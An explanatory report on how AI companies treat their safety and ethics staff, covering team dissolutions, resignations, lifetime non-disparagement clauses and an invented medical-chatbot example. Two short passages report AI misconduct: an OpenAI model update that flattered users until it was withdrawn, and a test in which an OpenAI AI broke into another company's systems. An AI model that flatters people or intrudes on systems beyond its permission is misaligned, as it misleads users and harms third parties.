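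Some of the unhappiness probably had wider causes. Demis Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive earlier in August. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in California, and that the lab was losing some independence. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported "a groundswell of pushback" from DeepMind employees before the change. People already upset about this would naturally distrust another transfer out of the lab. There is no public sign so far that global affairs has changed or held back any of the team's results.

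### Staff who criticise their employers anyway

Many employees of AI companies have publicly criticised their employers and kept their jobs. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the company's legal demands on nonprofits that had criticised it didn't "seem great". He introduced the remark as "possibly a risk to my whole career", so he evidently wasn't sure he was allowed to make it.

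Such criticism became bolder in 2026. That September, several Anthropic employees publicly backed Jacob Coxon's criticism of the company. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed open letters at tense moments between the companies and the government. Curi also reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

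Researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the speed of technological progress ultimately drove policy. The employees may be exaggerating their influence, as campaigners often do. But a source close to the Trump administration also noticed it, complaining that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington.

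This is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies silence their staff in general. Philip Morris would hardly have let its scientists campaign for tobacco regulation in the 1980s. But some staff probably have more freedom to speak than others. Curi attributed this freedom largely to scarcity. A few researchers are so hard to replace that companies have offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A policy analyst or a junior tester lacks that bargaining power and is less likely to risk a public argument with an employer.

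Staff sign their names to views on regulation and the risk of extinction, but they are much more guarded about what happens inside their companies. The people who described OpenAI's caution about job losses spoke anonymously, as did the engineers who talked to Fortune about DeepMind. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it accused them of mishandling sensitive information, not of holding the wrong opinions.

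## Ethics and safety staff inside product organisations

Publication review and press rules apply to concerns that somebody has already raised, and many concerns are never raised. Staff in embedded ethics roles regularly have to decide which problems to raise with their managers and how to phrase them, and publication reviewers never see the problems these staff leave out.

### Working without authority

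For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at large technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and conferences. The ethics staff mostly found engineers and product managers agreeable, but could rarely make them do anything. The staff needed engineers' time and often part of the product's budget, and the product manager controlled both. If a fix threatened the launch date, they were usually told there was no time.

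Company targets made this harder. One interviewee had interned at a company that earned its money from user engagement. To justify slowing a feature down, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving it alone. He never saw anyone produce such evidence. He also had three bosses in three months because of reorganisations, which made it hard to find out what the company had already tried.

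Some staff do ethics and safety work as volunteers. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people whose work directly affected AI products, at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Fourteen worked alone, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Many volunteers struggled to fit this work into their performance reviews. A volunteer who annoys a product team may therefore damage their career and get no credit even if they were right.

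Under these conditions, it makes sense for staff to be selective about which disputes they pursue. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff worked closely with teams that cared and sometimes gave up entirely on those that didn't. As a result, the products that most need criticism may get the least. One director told the interviewer that he had never needed his company's fairness team and that fairness problems "rarely surface", although academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised his part of the company for racial bias.

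### Turning a moral objection into a business case

Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people for *Owning Ethics* (2019), all at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most of the interviewees led teams or had ethics in their job description. The researchers also did fieldwork at meetings and industry events. They found that companies commonly treated ethics as a legal, financial or reputational risk. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

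Ethics staff learn to present their concerns as matters of product quality or publicity. One woman interviewed by Ali and colleagues rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and told them instead that she was there to help them make a better product. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. These tactics are sensible and probably get a lot of faults fixed, but they can also change what the company thinks the problem is.

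The invented medical chatbot gave 24 of its 30 dangerous answers to people who were already ill. An ethicist on the product team thinks it is wrong to expose sick people to a danger they don't know about. She wants the chatbot to stop answering their questions about medicines until engineers have fixed it, and the company to warn the people the chatbot has already advised.

If a safety employee presents a problem with a product's medical answers as a legal risk, a lawyer may add a line to the terms of use telling people to consult a doctor. This might reduce what the company has to pay in a lawsuit, but sick users would get the same answers as before.

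She could argue that bad advice loses customers. Suppose each of the 1,000 conversations is with a different person. If half of the 24 sick people notice the bad advice and leave, the company loses 12 users. If a prominent warning drives away 3% of all users, the company loses 30, so by this argument it should not show the warning.

She could also ask for a target, and the manager might agree to cut the overall failure rate from 3% to 2.5%. Engineers could then fix five of the six failures among other users and none of the 24 among sick users. That would leave 25 failures in 1,000 conversations, so the team would meet its target while the failure rate among sick users stayed at 12%. A separate target for sick users would solve this, but the manager responsible for meeting it would have to agree to it first.

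None of these versions includes her wish to warn people the chatbot has already advised, or the option of not offering medical advice at all. Several people Ali and colleagues interviewed remembered a problem for which the right solution was not to use AI.

In April 2025, some expert testers said that a planned update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model felt slightly off, but they had no figures to support this concern. OpenAI released the update because its formal tests looked good and users in a trial liked it. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, and the company later called the launch decision wrong. The testers' impression was better evidence than the figures, which did not measure flattery.

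Some ways of presenting a concern preserve more of its substance. One person Rakova and colleagues interviewed took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to important colleagues, who could then see the harm for themselves. Regulation can also help, because a law can protect a group whether or not its members are profitable customers. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, found that staff often cite existing or expected laws to win support for their work. They also reported warnings from several studies that relying too much on profit turns ethics into branding.

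### How far to trust interviews with volunteers

Three groups of researchers, each interviewing a different sample, heard about ethics staff who had to justify their work in business terms, so this is very unlikely to be limited to one company. Interviews are good evidence that this happens and of how it happens, but much weaker evidence of how often.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 25 had seen a launch deadline override an ethical concern. The share among everyone contacted could then be anywhere from about 13%, if none of the other 125 had seen this, to about 97%, if all of them had.

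We can't easily tell which way this biases the results. Frustrated people may be more willing to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are. But people who know about the most serious cases may be the most afraid of breaking a contract, which would make companies look better. Rakova and colleagues recruited some participants through recommendations from others, so some probably knew each other and had similar views.

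The researchers also heard mainly from the staff who raised concerns. A product manager might remember a blocked concern as a vague complaint made the day before launch. Without the product's test results, interviews cannot establish whose account is right.

Many of the researchers also worked for technology companies. *Walking the Walk* had one author at Google, and five of the 2026 review's nine authors were at Microsoft. Their employers may have reviewed the papers before publication. The studies are still quite critical, which counts in the companies' favour. However, the interview studies generally don't name the companies, so they embarrass none of them in particular.

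### What newer research adds

The 2026 review is the best check on whether the early findings still apply. Deng and colleagues read 161 studies of people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025, and found real progress since about 2022. Before then, individual enthusiasts did much of the work, often without a set process. More recent studies describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and formal internal rules. At some companies, documenting a model's behaviour now counts towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought the industry had become more serious about AI ethics.

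However, more than 120 of the 161 studies, both early and recent, mentioned that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. This evidence again relies heavily on interviews, which is a weakness. Researchers used interviews in 106 of the studies, but only three studies reported structured observation of people at work and only two ran controlled experiments.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) studied professionals' experiences with AI bias and found emotional and moral fatigue. It recommended building ethics into the development process instead of relying on the determination of a few isolated people. That fits the earlier interviews, in which one man described leaving his company because he expected to become its whistleblower and had no protection.

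There is much less research on safety teams at the leading AI labs, and its findings are more favourable. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, all the participants from these companies described regular internal discussion of AI that improves itself. One was impressed that leaders raised the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them, but some academics felt that their institutions discouraged the subject. People inside a lab may therefore be able to talk freely about extreme risks, though this doesn't show whether they can delay a launch.

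The labs' written promises vary a lot. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published safety plans and gave NVIDIA 75%, Anthropic 50% and Google DeepMind 10% on risk culture. It rated Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, as arguably the strongest on encouraging staff to speak up. These grades measure what companies wrote down, so a company with a low grade could still treat its staff well.

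### What happened to the teams

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had the sole job of helping product groups apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft cut the team from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven in October 2022, then closed it in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 layoffs. According to Platformer's report at the time, a Microsoft vice president had told the team in 2022 that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers, and that responsible AI work would move further into the product teams. Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI to set its rules, and two months after the closure it said nearly 350 employees still worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

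Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members went to the group building its generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said the move would help it meet future needs and that the team's former members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety and policy teams. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024. That October it disbanded AGI Readiness, the policy team led by Miles Brundage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can.) The team's economists moved to the new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and Brundage arranged for some other projects to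 move to a new mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam.

OpenAI also disbanded the mission alignment team in early 2026, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Some of Brundage's projects had therefore lost two teams in about 16 months. Achiam said the team's research was "wrapping up", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. He had left the company by August.

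In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

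| Team | Size | Stated reason for the change | Where the people or work went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Ethics and Society, closed 2023 | About 30 in 2020, then about seven | More of the work should happen in product teams | Product teams and a central office |
| Meta Responsible AI, split up 2023 | No official figure | Meeting the company's future needs | Mostly generative AI products |
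| OpenAI Superalignment, dissolved 2024 | No official figure | Integrating the work more deeply into research | Wider research teams |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness, disbanded 2024 | No official figure | No separate reason, but its leader was leaving | Chief economist, mission alignment and other teams |
| OpenAI mission alignment, disbanded by early 2026 | Seven | Research "wrapping up" | Other teams |
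| OpenAI preparedness, 2026 | No official figure | Reportedly "streamlining" | Disputed, as OpenAI says the team remains |

In most of these cases the company described the change as spreading the work around rather than ending it. That can be true. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). But he also estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to 16 within months. This is one critic's count, and it doesn't include everyone who worked on the safety of existing products.

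When a team is closed and its staff are scattered, they are harder to count, and their new managers can gradually give them other work. Nobody has the job of noticing when this happens. Google's 2026 decision to move its responsibility team into global affairs at least kept the team together.

### Jan Leike and other departures

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In the same posts he said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research, but he did not complain that anyone had blocked a paper.

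Sutskever left the same week but wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Some prominent researchers outside the company, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought at the time that fears of AI threatening humanity were overblown. Anyone who agreed with them might have thought disbanding Superalignment was a reasonable staffing decision. But OpenAI had called the problem urgent when it set up the team, so Leike was holding the company to its own judgment.

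Leike left OpenAI over resources and strategy, so a more generous publication policy wouldn't have kept him there. Nicholas Carlini and Tom Cunningham, whose departures were the best documented of 2025, left Google DeepMind and OpenAI at least partly over limits on publishing, and more computing power wouldn't have kept Carlini at DeepMind.

Brundage and Kokotajlo both had mixed reasons for leaving OpenAI. Kokotajlo thought the company was not ready for the technology it was building, but he also described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI's risks and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what people could publish. A policy researcher who had worked with Brundage left soon after him because she no longer saw a place for her kind of work inside the company.

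In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic after writing that he constantly felt pressure "to set aside what matters most". Both publicly objected to what their company did or the pressures it created, so neither is a good example of suppressed speech.

Other departures are harder to interpret, and counting them all as protests would exaggerate the evidence. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 after she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about protecting children. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July after less than a year and has not given a reason. According to Kanchwala's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026), she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, and it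 had not named a replacement by August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed that summer's executive changes mainly to business strategy, and one source called them an overdue removal of weak leaders.

### The case for putting safety staff in product teams

Embedded staff can see a product while it is still easy to change. The staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when a team consulted them at the idea stage, because their suggestions could shape the design. If the team waited until it had trained the model, the staff could usually only ask for a delay or hurried repairs.

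Staff inside a company can properly measure a problem that outsiders have spotted and get the product changed, as they did at Twitter. In 2020 users noticed that its photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces. Twitter's own researchers tested the software and found that it favoured white people over Black people by 4 percentage points and women over men by 8. In 2021 the company stopped automatically cropping most photos in its mobile app and published the researchers' results. Rumman Chowdhury, who had helped write *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, led Twitter's AI ethics team by then. Elon Musk cut most of that team after he bought the company in 2022.

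In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw tools meant to read people's emotions from their faces, after experts inside and outside the company had questioned the science. This correction came after customers had started using the tools. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had less success in changing an image generator that it feared would harm artists. Former employees told Platformer that the company launched a test version without the team's main proposals, but Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the concerns.

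Safety work has also delayed releases. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download and modify, and that could not be recalled once released, to run more safety tests. It released the model on August 5, after its researchers had trained versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking and judged that these stayed below the company's high-risk threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow development of its new model, Astra, to strengthen internal safety controls, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型安全引发担忧 AI伦理负责人离职* (2026). This followed a test in which its AI broke into another company's systems, so a visible incident may have persuaded managers more than anything staff had told them.

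Long-term safety research has improved ordinary products too. Goldman noted that some of the best methods for keeping chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from people studying how to control future AGI.

These examples probably understate what embedded staff achieve. Metcalf and colleagues pointed out that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. An ethicist who persuades a team to drop a bad idea in its first week may leave no more public trace than one the team ignored.

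### What a separate team gains and loses

A separate team doesn't need a product manager's approval to do well, so it can object more freely. But the product team may not tell it much, or may not know it exists. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replied, and only one had.

Independence doesn't guarantee influence either. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Participants at Rakova and colleagues' workshop thought internal reviewers had better information, while outside groups could apply pressure with less fear of the consequences. Several groups at the workshop wanted someone to have the power to stop an AI system altogether, a decision that other interests couldn't overrule.

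Suppose an embedded tester learns about 90% of a product's serious problems but feels safe pressing only 40% of those, so she presses 36% of the total (0.9 × 0.4). A separate team that learns about 45% of the problems and presses 80% of those also presses 36%. If the tester stayed with the product team but reported to someone outside it, she might press 80% of what she learned, or 72% of the total. Engineers would probably tell her less once she no longer answered to their manager. But even if she learned about only 60% of the problems, she would press 48% of the total, still more than under either of the first two arrangements.

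A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a similar process. Their companies required an impact assessment when work on a product began, and a committee then had to approve any "sensitive" product. The assessment form could ask whether sick people would use the medical chatbot, and a yes would automatically send it to the committee, so an embedded ethicist would not have to persuade a product manager that the committee should review it.

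## Agreements not to criticise the company

An ethicist who loses an argument with a product team can resign and speak publicly about it, but what she can safely say depends partly on the agreements she has signed. Non-disparagement agreements can forbid even true criticism, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both used ones meant to last for life.

### How the clauses work

Some companies put a promise not to criticise them in the employment contract, which staff sign before they know what they might want to say. Others put it in the paperwork for departing staff, who know what they might say but may have money at stake.

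The wording determines what counts as criticism. A narrow clause might cover only false or malicious statements, which would add little to defamation law, while a broad one covers any negative remark. If a former tester of the invented medical chatbot wrote, "I wouldn't let my mother use this," a defamation claim would probably fail. She might still have broken a broad clause, because truth is not normally a defence to breaking a contract.

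A clause against criticising the company can end with the job, end after a fixed period, or last for life. A lifetime clause is unusually broad at an AI company because it also covers products the company builds twenty years later.

Some agreements also forbid the people who sign them to reveal that the agreements exist. Outsiders then can't tell whether a former employee is quiet because she has no complaints or because she signed an agreement. Readers of Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Fallout* (2024) suggested that researchers post a dated statement on their websites saying they are under no secret agreement, and take it down if they ever sign one. Communications companies use the same method to hint that they have received a secret government order. It only helps if people post the statement before they sign a secret agreement, and a company might argue that taking it down breaks the agreement.

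A departing employee who refuses to sign may lose severance pay or shares. An employee who signs and later breaks the agreement may be sued. If the promise is mutual, the company also agrees not to criticise the employee, which can help when the employee is looking for a job.

### OpenAI's exit papers

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Units that an employee had already earned were called "vested". The units had no public market, so staff could sell them only in tender offers, which OpenAI arranged occasionally.

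The papers people signed on joining OpenAI required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units. A general release usually means giving up the right to sue, so few people thought much about it. When they left, they found that OpenAI's version also contained a non-disparagement agreement.

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed the terms on May 17, 2024. According to a passage from her article quoted by Willison (2024), the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and "even acknowledging that the NDA exists" violated it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested units.

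Piper's second article, based on leaked documents, described how OpenAI pressured people to sign. The company gave some people seven days to sign instead of 60. Its lawyer refused one person's request for more time and discouraged them from consulting their own lawyer. According to Mowshowitz, though, the company always extended the deadline in the end. When staff objected to the threat to cancel their units, OpenAI warned instead that it could exclude them from future tender offers.

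Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign the papers and was therefore free to talk about them. Mowshowitz wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, which is hard to check because people who signed could not say so. Kokotajlo said his vested units were worth about $1.7 million and made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

At exactly 85%, the family would have had about $2 million in total, including $300,000 outside the units. Imagine a colleague in the same position who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that OpenAI will carry out its threat to cancel her units. Refusing to sign costs her $425,000 on average (0.25 × $1.7 million). If OpenAI does cancel them, her family is left with $300,000 instead of $2 million. Even if it doesn't, it can stop her from selling them. Signing costs her no money. She may have a week to decide, and former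 colleagues aren't allowed to tell her what they did.

In return for that risk, she keeps the right to criticise OpenAI, a right that will probably earn her nothing. If she has an important warning to give, the public gets most of the benefit while she bears all the cost. Most of the people who signed probably had no particular warning in mind and assumed the papers were normal, so it seems unfair to call them greedy, as one of Mowshowitz's readers did.

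### What Altman knew, and whom OpenAI released

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and "did not know this was happening", in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

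The leaked documents made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the corporate papers that gave OpenAI its unusual power to take units back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that he was to blame for how long it had lasted. But the blogger Hasnain, quoting the Vox article, notes that Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their units. A chief executive might well sign corporate papers without reading every line, but it is much less likely that nobody in senior management understood such a plain letter.

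OpenAI also said it had noticed the problem in February, but its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, signed documents with similar language as late as April 29. The company acted quickly only after the story came out. Altman and other executives answered questions about the agreement at a staff meeting on May 22, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

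The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their promise not to criticise the company "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Quartz reported. That exception probably applied mainly to senior people who had negotiated their own terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees.

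Mowshowitz doubted that the letter was legally binding, because it was not a new contract and said only that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the old one. He also pointed out that the letter did not mention tender offers. This was the better objection, because former employees still have a strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it won't let them sell their units. In June OpenAI said that former staff could take part in tender offers on the same terms as current staff.

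### The "Right to Warn" letter and Anthropic's clauses

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the "Right to Warn" letter on June 4, 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI, and six of the thirteen signed anonymously. Members of the group accused OpenAI of using "hardball tactics" to keep workers from voicing concerns, according to a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

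The letter made four requests of companies. First, it asked them not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding money people had already earned. Second, it asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Third, it asked companies to let current and former staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Fourth, it asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

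Companies could easily have granted the first request, because it would not have required them to reveal anything. The fourth is much harder to accept, because the employee would judge whether the other channels had failed, and a mistaken judgment could make dangerous information public.

Mowshowitz spoke to a lawyer who drafts employment agreements. The lawyer thought most of what OpenAI did was standard practice, apart from the seven-day deadline and the extreme reading of "release of claims", and would have been surprised if Anthropic wasn't using non-disparagement clauses too.

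In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to a claim on the online forum LessWrong that the company had asked some staff to promise not to criticise it. He said Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He acknowledged that the terms conflicted with the company's mission and said it had been removing them since June 1. He added that people who had signed could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

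Anthropic's version was much milder than OpenAI's. An employee who refused to sign a severance agreement would lose an extra payment but keep the money she had already earned. But McCandlish admitted that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, and his promise covered only safety concerns. Anthropic started removing the terms only two weeks after Piper's first article, so bad publicity for a competitor may have contributed to the decision.

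### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind's clause first came to wide public attention when Sofia Liguori broke it in October 2026. Liguori, a research engineer in London, had joined in May 2023 to work on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She objected to Google's military contracts rather than a test result, and she was not safety staff.

At first, Liguori was mainly concerned about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon provide computing services to Israel. Google has said this work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. When Liguori returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her immediate colleagues about the war in Gaza and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. A senior manager refused, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

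Liguori then began posting links to news articles in internal channels. She said the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking its rules against "aggressive language". Many news reports on Gaza discuss accusations of genocide, so deleting links for containing the word also removes much of the news about Gaza, even if an employer can reasonably ask staff to be civil to each other.

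In April 2026 more than 600 employees petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to make a deal with the Pentagon for classified work, but Google signed one anyway. Liguori stopped working the next day, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on October 20. In a letter urging colleagues to "stay human", she wrote that she no longer believed the company's technology would do more good than harm (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

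She then gave interviews to several news organisations, knowing that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. She told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different". A second DeepMind researcher resigned in October over the company's military work, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

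Liguori's interviews prompted other British employees to check their contracts, and they found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion, some comparing the company to the state in George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post, which had seen one contract and interviewed two employees, reported the protest on November 3. One employee told the newspaper that "the public wants to know and deserves to know" about possible harms (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

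Google responded that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. An executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson said Google had recently removed the post-employment ban from contracts for new hires, as Walker (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind: contracts ban criticism for life*.

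| Who | What the contract says | What Google has said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New hires | No criticism while employed | The ban no longer continues after they leave |
| Current staff on old contracts | No criticism for life | It won't enforce the ban once they have left |
| Former staff on old contracts | No criticism for life | It does not apply the ban to them |

None of this gives anyone still working at DeepMind more freedom to criticise it in public. Staff on old contracts want Google to remove the clause so they don't have to rely on what an executive told them. On December 1, Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company was looking to amend the old contracts, but Google doesn't appear to have announced such a change.

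Liguori probably deserves much of the credit for the promise not to enforce the clause, which came two weeks after she resigned. Whether she caused the change for new hires is less clear, because Google has not said when it made that change. She also told Steinhorn that no other leading lab had such a restrictive clause. This may be right, but it is difficult to verify because the labs don't publish their employment contracts.

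DeepMind's London staff may soon be better placed to ask for written changes. About 1,200 of them were due to vote on a union, which organisers wanted mainly so that people could refuse certain work on ethical grounds. According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate over issues such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which projects people work on.

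### Would a court enforce them?

No court appears to have ruled on either company's clause. A commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought OpenAI's agreement was "completely unenforceable". Contract law generally requires each side to give something in return for the other's promise, and courts disfavor surprise terms. OpenAI asked people for a new promise in exchange for units they had already earned, and had warned them only with the line about a general release. But the commenter had not seen the contracts and warned that California law might change the analysis.

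Those arguments work less well against DeepMind. Its staff agreed to the clause when they accepted the job, so they received something in return and had the chance to read it. They would have to rely more on its extreme length and on the public interest in what they had to say. British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, even after they leave, but it doesn't protect every public criticism. An engineer who revealed that her company was hiding a danger to the public would have a much stronger case than one who said its military contracts were immoral.

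Courts in Britain and the United States can sometimes hold a company to a promise not to enforce a contract if somebody has relied on that promise. The promises from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are therefore probably worth more than Mowshowitz suggested. But a former employee who is afraid of going to court might have to do so to find out whether the company is bound by its promise.

### How a weak clause still silences people

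Suppose a former DeepMind engineer thinks there is only a 2% chance that Google will sue her, and is certain she would win. Defending herself would cost £150,000, most of which she might get back afterwards. Her expected cost is at most £3,000, but she may not have £150,000 to pay lawyers in the meantime, and she can avoid the risk entirely by saying nothing. Google's parent company, worth around $3.5 trillion, could easily afford the expense.

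One DeepMind employee told the Washington Post that if the clause is not enforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". We don't know whether Google intended this. Companies often copy old clauses into new contracts without thinking about them, and a clause can intimidate people even if nobody meant it to.

The clause can only frighten people who remember it, though. Many of Liguori's colleagues seem to have looked for it only after she spoke out, so it probably does little to explain why they hadn't criticised Google earlier. OpenAI's agreement was much more likely to silence people, because the company gave it to them as they left and made a large sum of money depend on it.

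Liguori told Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) that there is a difference between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". Her point is supported by the lack of any public sign that Google has sued her. But she took the risk before Google said it wouldn't enforce the clause, and others can't safely assume that a company will treat them the same way. Google might have been less tolerant of a former safety tester describing dangerous results than of an energy researcher condemning contracts that newspapers had already covered.

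### Why companies want these promises

People take a former employee's criticism seriously because they assume she knows what happened inside the company. If her criticism is unfair, the company may be unable to answer it without revealing confidential information about its products or about her. She may also have joined a competitor that benefits from it. These are real problems, particularly after a bitter departure.

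A non-disparagement agreement is easiest to defend when it is part of a settlement in which both sides promise to stop attacking each other and the employee receives extra money. She knows what she is giving up and can refuse without losing anything she has earned. The lawyer who spoke to Mowshowitz went further, and thought anyone who receives equity should expect to sign such a clause. But AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which carried Piper's second article, noted that threatening to take back vested equity was fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

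Even a fair settlement can harm people outside it. If a company pays a tester $100,000 to stop calling its chatbot dangerous, both may be happy with the deal, but the chatbot's users lose a warning. A company could avoid this by exempting criticism about risks to the public, as the "Right to Warn" letter asked, and keeping the rest of the agreement.

Confidentiality agreements already protect companies' secrets, and defamation law deals with damaging lies. A broad non-disparagement clause mostly adds control over opinions and over true statements about public facts, which is hard to justify when the subject is whether a product is safe.

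Without the non-disparagement clause, former staff would still be bound by confidentiality. OpenAI's accusations against the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 were about confidentiality.

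## What staff may tell outside evaluators

Confidentiality rules are especially hard to apply to staff who work with outside evaluators, because their job is to tell outsiders things the public doesn't know. These staff can be fired for saying too much, but the evaluation may miss a danger if they say too little.

### Why evaluators need staff to talk

An evaluator studying an unreleased model or investigating what went wrong inside a company needs internal records, people who can explain them, and honest answers to questions nobody planned for.

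In the invented case of the medical chatbot, suppose the company gives an evaluator a random 100 of its 1,000 test conversations. On average, the sample would contain three dangerous answers, two or three of them to people who were already ill, which is too few to establish a pattern. If someone on the safety team mentions that sick users seemed to do worse, the evaluator can ask for all 200 of those users' conversations and find that 12% of them contain dangerous answers. Without that brief remark, which involves no documents, the evaluator might never ask.

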